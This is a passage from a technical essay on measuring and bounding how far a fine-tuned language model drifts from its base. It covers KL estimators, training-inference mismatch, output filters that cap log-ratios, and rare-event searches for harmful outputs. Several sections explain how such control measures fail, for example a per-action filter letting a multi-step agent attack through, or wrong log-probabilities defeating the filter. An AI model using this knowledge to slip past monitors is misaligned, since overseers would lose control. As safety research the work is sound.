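Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. When they tried to minimize the divergence alone, it grew with k1 in the loss, and it fell more slowly with k3 in the loss than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, k3 in the loss led to the optimum for the reverse divergence, as the formula predicts.

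They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. Putting k1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given divergence. Putting k3 in the loss gave about as much reward as using the correct gradient, probably because the model stayed close to its base, where the two divergences are nearly equal. But they also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, and these two were far apart at the start. In that experiment, using the correct gradient for each token steadily reduced KL(π‖π₀), while putting k3 in the loss made little progress.

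The same experiment exposed a second error. Most programs compute a separate penalty for each token, and the gradient of that penalty leaves out the effect of an early token on what comes later. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the successor opens with "no" half the time, and what follows "no" adds another 2 nats of divergence. Raising the share of "no" by one percentage point increases the total divergence by 0.042 nats, but the gradient of a per-token loss includes only the 0.022 nats from the first word. Tang and Munos found that the divergence fell faster when they used the gradient for whole outputs, and faster again when they reduced that gradient's noise.

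Other developers have changed the formula. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 because the exponential in k3 makes training unstable when whole outputs are scored at once. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) logs the value of k3 but trains with the gradient of k2. In both cases, the gradient becomes biased again if the samples come from an older version of the policy.

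### Four ways to apply the penalty

Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, on larger tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH collection of competition problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and, outside the training subject, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

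k3 in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models. They suggest that its high bias and variance may be responsible, and the phrase example above shows one way this could happen. k1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every strength except 0.1, and Qwen unstable at 1. (The paper describes the Qwen run at 0.1 as stable in one place and unstable in another.) Where training was stable, the model did about as well as one trained with no penalty, as expected for a gradient that averages zero.

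The other two configurations were stable throughout, and k1 in the reward gave better scores than k3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, its average relative gains were:

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

One model's large gain is outside the training subject and the other's is inside it, so it is hard to say what the better gradient improves. Shah and colleagues measured KL(π₀‖π) and entropy during training to look for an explanation. Using k3 in the loss kept KL(π₀‖π) lower, as expected if it penalizes that divergence, but they say neither measurement explains the difference in scores.

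A more informative test used the estimators in both the reward and the loss, which restores both terms of the gradient. On Qwen2.5-7B with β at 0.1, using k3 in both places worked better than using it in the loss alone, and it gave the best scores on the science questions. The missing term therefore seems to matter more than the choice between k1 and k3.

These experiments can show which configurations train reliably and score well at a given β, but not which keeps the successor closest to its base. The same β restrains the model by different amounts under different penalties. Raising β lowered the scores in both stable configurations, so k3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because it restrained the model more. It would be fairer to compare the scores of runs with the same KL(π‖π₀).

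Training without a KL penalty can also produce higher scores. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best. But when the samples came from a policy several updates old, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized training that was otherwise unstable.

### Less noise in the gradient

Amini and colleagues compared two unbiased gradients, one based on k1 and the other on the next-token estimator, so any consistent difference between the resulting models should come from noise. They trained the GPT-2 film-review model five times with each gradient to earn a high score from a sentiment classifier. The reward and divergence varied widely across the k1 runs, while all five runs with the next-token estimator reached a high reward at a moderate divergence.

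Five repeats at one β can show that training has become more predictable, but not that it achieves more reward for the same divergence. To test that, the researchers trained 18 models with each gradient, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. They then picked out the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. The next-token estimator had produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significantly higher than the half or so expected if the gradients were equally good.

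This design compares rewards at similar divergences, which avoids the problem of comparing different penalties at the same β. But the model is small, the task is simple, and the reward is the classifier's own score, so a model could do well by exploiting the classifier. Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that the next-token gradient never has a larger expected error than the k1 gradient. Its proof replaces independent copies of a text with a single text, the same step that fails in their refuted theorem about the estimates. The improvement is therefore an experimental result that may not hold for every model.

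### Samples from an older policy

Training programs usually draw a large batch of outputs and then update the weights several times before drawing more. By the last update, the samples come from an older policy, π_old. If the program averages the current policy's log-ratios over these old samples, the expected result is

KL(π_old‖π₀) − KL(π_old‖π).

This expected value is below the old policy's divergence, and usually below the current policy's too, since the divergence tends to grow during training. At the first update, the old policy is often the base. The expected value is then −KL(π₀‖π), or −0.277 nats in the three-output example, where the true divergence is 0.347.

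Amini and colleagues describe another version in popular PPO libraries. These reweight the old samples to represent the current policy, but take the log-ratio between the old policy and the base. The expected value is

KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π‖π_old),

which is always too low unless the policy hasn't moved since it produced the samples. PPO tries to keep each move small, so the error may be small too, but PPO's limit on sampled ratios doesn't guarantee that. Putting the next-token estimator into this formula adds a further error, because it averages over the old policy's choices at each position.

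In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on one of its open models, the company DeepSeek-AI describes a partial correction. It multiplies each token's k3 by π/π_old for that token. At any given prefix, the average is then

Σ π_old · (π/π_old) · k3 = Σ π · k3,

which is the exact next-token divergence of the current policy. The gradient is also right for that token, because the weight π/π_old changes with the current policy and so supplies the missing second term. According to DeepSeek-AI, the uncorrected k3 gives extremely large weights to tokens that the current policy has made much rarer than the base, and the resulting noise gradually degrades the model. In the phrase example, that weight would be 5,000.

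The result is unbiased only token by token, though DeepSeek-AI calls it an unbiased KL estimate. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that ratios of this kind correct the next token but not the prefix before it. In the yes-or-no example, suppose the old policy still opened with "no" 10% of the time, like the base, and the current one does so 50% of the time. The corrected estimate is then 0.71 nats, while the true divergence is 1.51. The estimate is too low when the successor has moved towards prefixes where it diverges more, and too high when it has moved away from them.

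Reweighting whole outputs would remove this error, but the number of samples needed grows roughly as e to the power of KL(π‖π_old). That divergence can grow quickly. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained small Qwen3 models on arithmetic puzzles while the sampling program kept the original weights. The gap between the training and sampling programs' log-probabilities for a whole response grew by about 0.7 nats per training step. At that rate it would reach 7 nats after ten steps, about the same as the total divergence in the film-review test.

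Even single-token ratios soon became unreliable. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, their effective sample size fell below half the batch size at step 11. A Gaussian formula had predicted step 14, but the ratios had a heavier tail than the formula assumes.

### When two programs run the same weights

The program that generates outputs and the one that calculates gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. If the training program's log-probabilities replace the sampling program's, the average k1 understates the sampler's divergence by KL(sampler‖trainer), as the formula in the previous section shows.

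That error can be small for each token but add up to a large total over a whole text. Li and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.02 nats per token when the sampling program stored its numbers in 8 bits to save memory. The gap came to 8.9 nats over long responses and stayed nearly constant during training. If 8.9 nats is the average difference in log-probability, a logged k1 would understate the sampler's divergence by that much. With 16-bit numbers the gap was below 0.001 nats per token, or less than 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

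*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also found a divergence between the two programs throughout training at 16 bits. Making both calculate in the same order removed it.

The sampler's divergence is usually the one that matters for safety, because users receive outputs from a fast generation program rather than the training program. An evaluator can take the successor's log-probabilities from the generation program, but if the base's log-probabilities still come from the training program, a successor with the same weights as the base will appear to diverge from it. The safest approach is to score both models with the program and number format in which the successor will run.

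Differences of this size can also damage the model. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares vLLM, a widely used sampling program, with one that matches the training program bit for bit. Two runs with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model differed only in this mismatch. The reward under vLLM fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the reward under the matching program kept rising and reached 0.753.

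In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the k1 and k3 estimates of KL stayed nearly flat for 700 steps. A training run can therefore fail while its own KL estimates look normal. These estimates measured the distance from the previous policy, not from the base, so a KL from the base may not have stayed flat.

The same study checked whether each update had the intended effect in the sampling program. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities moved in the wrong direction, compared with none when the training and sampling programs matched. A KL penalty acts through the same updates, so it may restrain the training program's version of the policy better than the version people use.

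One way to correct the mismatch is to reweight each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that this is risky for mixture-of-experts models because a few tokens have enormous ratios. On the tokens measured, a bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as large with exact reweighting as with none. Developers therefore cap or discard large ratios, which brings back some of the bias. DeepSeek-AI instead reduces the mismatch itself by recording which experts the sampling program used and making the training program use the same ones.

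### Temperature and truncation

Sampling settings cause a similar mismatch within one program if it records log-probabilities before applying the settings. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

If log-probabilities are recorded before the top-p cut, k1 is too low by the average of −log(probability kept), summed over the tokens. In the earlier example, where the successor only cuts off the bottom 1% of the probability at each token, k1 would be zero over 1,000 tokens instead of 10.05 nats.

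*DeepSeek-V3.2* saves the list of tokens kept at each truncation during sampling and applies the same truncation to the current policy during training. According to the report, without this step the sampling policy and the current policy choose from different sets of tokens, which makes training unstable.

Temperature can make the logged figure too high or too low, depending on which divergence one wants to know. If the three outputs are single tokens, sampling the successor at a temperature of 0.5 squares their probabilities and rescales them, so it produces C 47% of the time instead of 40%.

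| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| Logged k1: outputs sampled at 0.5, log-probabilities recorded at 1 | 0.469 |
| Successor at 1, base at 1 | 0.347 |
| Successor at 0.5, base at 1 | 0.479 |
| Successor at 0.5, base at 0.5 | 1.240 |

The logged value is too high for the successor at its normal temperature and slightly too low for the successor as sampled. If the base would also have run at a temperature of 0.5, the logged value is less than half the true divergence. Lowering the temperature of both models increases the difference between them, because C becomes even more common in the successor and almost disappears from the base. An evaluator therefore has to decide which settings belong to the trusted base before measuring the divergence.

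### Cut-off outputs and per-token averages

Training runs also limit the length of outputs. Shah and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 tokens in their mathematics runs. By the chain rule, the divergence is a sum of one term per token, so a program that stops at token 1,024 adds up only the first 1,024 terms. The missing terms can't be negative, so on average the total is either right or too low. If a successor diverges by 0.01 nats per token and would normally write 4,000 tokens, the logged total is 10.2 nats instead of 40. The total is correct if the deployed system has the same limit, but developers often allow a finished model to write longer outputs than it could in training.

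Some programs also leave certain outputs out of the average. Li and colleagues mention systems that set long responses aside to finish in a later batch, and others that filter responses by reward. Leaving out long responses usually makes the average total too low, because they have more tokens over which to diverge. Filtering by reward can raise or lower it.

The largest error may come from misreading the units. KL in GRPO logs is normally given in nats per token, so reading it as the total for 1,000-token outputs understates the divergence by a factor of 1,000. Multiplying by the average length gives only a rough correction, as the earlier example with outputs of 10 and 1,000 tokens showed. The program should log the sum of the per-token values for each output and then average the sums.

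### Does a low logged KL show that the successor stayed near its base?

A logged KL estimate doesn't show how far the successor is from its base unless the evaluator knows how the program calculated it. Suppose a log shows a k1 of 0.01 per token for 1,000-token outputs, and the program recorded the log-probabilities before the sampler cut off the bottom 1% of the probability at each token. The logged figure corresponds to 10 nats per output, and the cut adds another 10, so the successor as sampled is about 20 nats from its base. That was the limit for one of the agents that learned to say nothing.

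Knowing that the developer used a KL penalty doesn't settle the question either. The penalty may have had no effect on average, as happens when k1 is used in the loss, or it may have limited the reverse divergence, which can stay small while the successor moves hundreds of nats away. It may also have been very weak. DeepSeek-AI reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in subjects such as mathematics.

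The choice of prefixes can also hide a failure. Li and colleagues found that some runs collapsed while a KL measured on the sampler's prefixes showed no sign of it. That KL compared the model with one trained on fresh samples, not with the base. But a logged KL from the base can miss a collapse in the same way if it is measured on an old policy's prefixes, because it doesn't cover the texts that only the new policy writes.

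A high logged k1 is more informative than a low one. If the base's log-probabilities are accurate and the program sums them over whole outputs, stale samples, truncation and mismatched software can only lower the average k1 relative to the sampler's true divergence. The same isn't true of k3, as the previous section explained.

To measure how far the finished successor has moved, an evaluator has to draw new outputs from it, using the same software, settings and length limit as in deployment, and score them against the original base. This removes the errors that come from training, but the new sample can still miss rare outputs.

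## How can a bound be secured when sampling alone cannot give it?

A developer can enforce an upper bound with a filter that checks the log-ratio of each output before release and replaces any output that scores too high, so nobody has to estimate the tail. An evaluator who can't change how the successor is deployed can search for rare behaviour directly or measure a quantity that rare outputs can't dominate, but these options are weaker.

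### Replacing outputs with a high log-ratio

The filter draws an output y from the successor and computes L(y). If L(y) is at most c, it releases y. Otherwise it discards y, draws a new output from the base, and releases that one unchecked.

An output can therefore reach the user in two ways. It can come straight from the successor, with probability π(y), but only if L(y) ≤ c, which means that π(y) ≤ e^c · π₀(y). Or it can come from the base after a discard, with probability q · π₀(y), where q is the share of the successor's outputs that the filter discards. Adding the two gives

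released probability of y ≤ (e^c + q) · π₀(y) ≤ (e^c + 1) · π₀(y).

The log-ratio of the released policy to the base never exceeds log(e^c + 1), so the KL divergence, which is the average of that log-ratio under the released policy, can't exceed it either. With c = 3, no output is more than 21.1 times as likely as under the base, and the divergence is at most 3.05 nats. An event with a one-in-a-million probability under the base has a probability below 22 in a million under the released policy, whereas a KL limit of 3.05 nats alone would allow about 26%.

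The proof requires no sample, so it also covers behaviour that no test has revealed. In the hidden-text example, the filter replaces the text with a base output, so the released policy is practically identical to the base.

Discarding every output above the threshold is stricter than the bound requires. With c = 1 in the three-output example, the filter discards C whenever the policy samples it, so C reaches the user in 4% of outputs, less often than under the base. A smoother filter keeps an output above the threshold with probability e^c · π₀(y)/π(y). C then reaches the user in 28% of outputs, and the same bound holds.

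### What the filter costs

The main drawback of filtering is that it discards useful outputs. If the log-ratios in the repeated film-review test (mean 6.7 nats, standard deviation 3.3) were normally distributed, a filter with c = 3 would discard 87% of the successor's reviews. Setting c to 6.7 would keep half of them and limit the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 0.08%. Raising c to 13.3 would keep 98% but raise that limit to 60%.

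Training raises the probability of the outputs people want, so these also tend to have high log-ratios, and the filter cannot distinguish a better review from a leaked password. Taylor showed that a quantilizer makes the best possible use of the same cap. A developer can approximate one by drawing 21 outputs from the base and letting the successor choose among them. An output can be chosen only if it is among the 21 draws, so it becomes at most 21 times as likely as under the base, however the successor chooses. This method doesn't need log-probabilities from either model, but it requires 21 draws and can't return anything better than the best of them.

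The filter also has to check an output before anyone acts on it, which is a problem for agents. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and at each step the base would take the harmful action one time in 20. The base would complete the attack about once in ten trillion attempts. A successor that always takes the harmful action has a log-ratio of log 20, or 2.996, at each step. This is below c = 3, so a filter that checks each action separately would let the successor complete the attack every time.

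The limit must therefore apply to the whole course of action. One way to do this is to keep a running total of the log-ratios and switch permanently to the base before any action that would take the total above c. An agent that takes n actions could switch before any one of them or not at all. Each of these n + 1 possibilities adds at most e^c times the base's probability, so no course of action becomes more than (n + 1) · e^c times as likely as under the base. With c = 3, the ten-step attack becomes at most 221 times as likely, which is a probability of about 2 in 100 billion. However, an agent with a long task may spend most of it acting as the base.

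The filter relies on correct log-probabilities. If the computed log-ratios can be too low by up to 2 nats, the cap with c = 3 rises from about 21 to about 149. If the reported probabilities are just the base's own, the filter releases everything. For a model that reasons before it answers, the filter can score the reasoning and answer together. Capping the ratio for every such pair also caps it for the answer alone, because an answer's probability is a sum over lines of reasoning. The bound doesn't cover copies of the weights run without the filter.

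### Redrawing from the successor

The filter can instead keep drawing from the successor until an output passes, without falling back on the base. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) analyses this method. The base is a "safe" model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every such work, its divergence from the safe model for that work is at most k bits.

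Redrawing divides the probability of every acceptable output by the acceptance rate ν, the share of the successor's outputs that pass. No output then becomes more than e^c/ν times as likely as under the base, so the divergence is at most

c + log(1/ν).

Vyas and colleagues prove this bound and show that the filtered model's total variation distance from the original is at most 1 − ν. So if the filter rejects one output in a thousand, the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 falls by at most 0.001. They suggest setting the threshold at the median log-ratio, which makes ν one half and adds one bit to the bound.

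Sampling can bound the acceptance rate. Each output either passes or fails, so the number of passes follows a binomial distribution, which gives a valid confidence bound with no assumption about the tail. If 900 of 1,000 outputs pass with c = 3, the acceptance rate is at least 88% with 95% confidence, and the divergence is at most 3.12 nats. Falling back on the base instead of redrawing gives a slightly lower bound of 3.05 nats, which holds with certainty, but redrawing keeps more of what the successor learned.

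However, the acceptance rate depends on the prompt. On a prompt where only 1% of outputs pass, the bound rises to 7.6 nats, and testing other prompts won't reveal this. Averaging over prompts brings back the tail problem, since log(1/ν) is unbounded. The developer can avoid this by allowing at most m attempts before falling back on the base distribution. The divergence is then at most log(m · e^c + 1) on every prompt, which is 4.1 nats for three attempts with c = 3.

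Vyas and colleagues also combine two models trained on separate halves of the data. In one of their examples, each model reproduces a different memorized text half the time, and the two otherwise agree. Suppose the combined model gives each output the lower of the two probabilities, then rescales them to add up to 1. It never produces either text, and no output becomes more than twice as likely as under either model. The pessimistic imitator also takes the lowest probability, but it asks for help instead of rescaling. Combining models this way could remove a quirk that only one of two base models learned, but not one that both learned.

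A cap limits behaviour only relative to the base. Vyas and colleagues note that even a safe model will copy a text if the prompt contains it and asks for a copy. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. As in the silent teacher case, a limit built into the policy can hold exactly and still permit behaviour nobody wanted.

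### Choosing the cap from the base's record

So far c is arbitrary. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses it from data. The user sets a limit α on the average loss, which could be the share of outputs that break a rule, and supplies a base policy known to stay within that limit. The method reweights the base policy's past outputs to estimate the average loss under a series of caps. It starts with the tightest cap, moves to looser ones, and sets c to the last cap before the estimate first exceeds α.

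Each estimate also counts the next, unseen output as having the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy's average loss is at most α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one data point were replaced. The theorem assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so their experiments use approximations.

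The allowance limits how small a risk the method can certify. If the cap is 20 and none of 1,000 past outputs broke the rule, the estimate is still about 20/1,020, or 2%. Reducing it to 0.1% takes about 20,000 outputs. The guarantee holds only on average over prompts and possible sets of past data, so it doesn't cover any particular prompt.

In a synthetic test modelled on protein design, a small language model proposed sequences. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the constraints. The method kept the rate near the chosen tolerance, and with tolerances above 60% the controlled model did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. This shows that a cap need not reduce performance, but a safety case for a dangerous agent would need a tolerance thousands of times lower.

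### Searching for rare behaviour

An evaluator who can't impose a cap can still search for outputs that an ordinary sample would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always picked the most likely token, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Another model judged the answers, so its mistakes could account for some of the increase. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once in 10,000 samples.

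One method is importance sampling from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful one is 2,000 times as likely under that version as under the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no cases, so it couldn't check the smallest estimates. One of these was a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4 on a request about belittling someone because of their gender. Paraphrasing the request raised the estimate to 0.15%, so a tiny rate on one prompt is weak evidence of a tiny rate on similar prompts.

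Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this variation between prompts. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces a given behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest values. Their formula assumes that −log of the highest p falls as a power of the number of prompts. If the highest p is e⁻²⁰ among 100 prompts and e⁻¹⁰ among 1,000, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is then e⁻²·⁵, or about 8%, although the highest p among the tested prompts was only about 0.005%.

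Jones and colleagues tested the formula on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The test and deployment prompts came from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users change their prompts.

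Another approach steers the sampling gradually. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the change by a rule that favours harder text. Combining runs that favour harder text to different degrees recovers the original probabilities. The method used about as many tokens as direct sampling but measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. In the far tail, some estimates changed by nearly their own size when the runs were twice as long, so only their order of magnitude is reliable.

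The score in this method can be any number computed from a finished text, so an evaluator could use the log-ratio and steer towards outputs that the successor has made much more likely. This would help if the log-ratio rises step by step on the way to the rare behaviour. It wouldn't help with the hidden text, because nothing in an ordinary output leads towards it. The program would have to restart from the beginning and pick the opening token by chance, with the same one-in-a-thousand probability as in plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues likewise say that properties that are almost always absent need a smoothly varying substitute score.

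Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but periodically shift effort towards prefixes that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. They report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety-related tasks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides the problem into successive thresholds. If there are six thresholds and a tenth of the remaining cases pass each one, the final event has a probability of one in a million. The paper considers only whether a particular token ranks first, and finds that a common simplifying assumption about the model's activations mainly leads to overestimates for rare events.

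### Why an empty search proves little

A successful search can show that a divergence is large. Suppose an evaluator finds a behaviour that appears in one in 10,000 of the successor's outputs but has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the base. This behaviour adds about 0.1 nats to the divergence, which is more than the 0.082 nats that would keep an event with a base probability of one in a million below 1% under the successor.

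An unsuccessful search doesn't show that a divergence is small. Each method needs a guide, such as a judge, a steering vector or a score, and the guide reflects what the evaluator thought to look for. If a successor had a rare behaviour that none of these guides detects, the search would return the same result as if the behaviour didn't exist.

A search that finds no harmful outputs can even give a weaker bound than a plain sample that finds none. Suppose half of N outputs, chosen at random, come from the successor and half from an unsafe version of it. Any harmful behaviour is then at least half as common in this mixture as in the successor. If none of the N outputs is harmful, the 3/N rule limits the rate in the mixture to 3/N, and so the rate in the successor to 6/N, whereas plain sampling would have given 3/N. To get a tighter bound, the evaluator would have to know that the unsafe version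 makes every harmful output more likely, including kinds nobody has thought of, and no sample can establish that.

### Measuring something bounded

The remaining option is to replace the KL divergence with a quantity that has a known range, so that a finite sample gives an upper bound. Total variation distance is the best-known choice. It equals the average, over the successor's outputs, of

max(0, 1 − r(y)),

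which always lies between 0 and 1. In the three-output example only C contributes, and the distance is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. With 10,000 outputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.012 whatever the two models are.

If the distance is at most d, an event with probability a₀ under the base has probability at most a₀ + d under the successor. This guarantee no longer improves much as events get rarer. Vyas and colleagues describe two models that are 1% apart, where the whole 1% is verbatim copying of a text. They argue that a 1% loss of quality might be acceptable, but copying 1% of the time probably isn't.

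A truncated KL divergence, which counts any log-ratio above a cap c as c, does better. The clipped averages from the discussion of lower bounds also give an upper bound on it. Truncation has the same effect as raising the base's probability of each output to at least e^(−c) times the successor's. With c = 20, this adds at most two billionths to the base probability of any event, so the guarantee for a one-in-a-million event hardly changes. But the evaluator loses protection against much rarer events, including those with zero probability under the base.

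For rare events it is better still to measure how much of the successor's probability lies above a cap on the ratio. This excess, δ, is the average of

max(0, 1 − e^c · r(y)),

and total variation distance is the special case c = 0. It slightly sharpens the earlier bound that combined a log-ratio threshold with the 3/N rule. For any event,

probability under the successor ≤ e^c · a₀ + δ.

The successor's probability of any event exceeds e^c times the base's by at most δ, and by exactly δ for the set of all outputs with log-ratios above c. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for models whose log-ratios are rarely far from their average.

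The table compares these measures for a successor whose log-ratios are normally distributed and whose true divergence is 0.01 nats. It shows the limits that a typical sample of 10,000 outputs would give with 95% confidence.

| What the evaluator relies on | One-in-a-million event | Event impossible for the base |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 6% | 6% |
| KL truncated at 20 nats | 0.5% | 0.2% |
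| Excess δ with c = 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Exact KL, if it were known | 0.16% | 0 |
| Filter with c = 3, no sample | 0.002% | 0 |

The excess gives a good limit here because the models are close and no sampled output exceeds the cap. For the film-review models, most outputs would exceed a cap of e³, so δ would be large and the limit would be useless.

An evaluator who measures the excess also learns what share of outputs the smoother filter would discard to impose the cap, because the two are exactly equal. In the example, the filter would replace at most 0.03% of outputs and lower the limit on the probability of the one-in-a-million event from about 320 in a million to 21 in a million.
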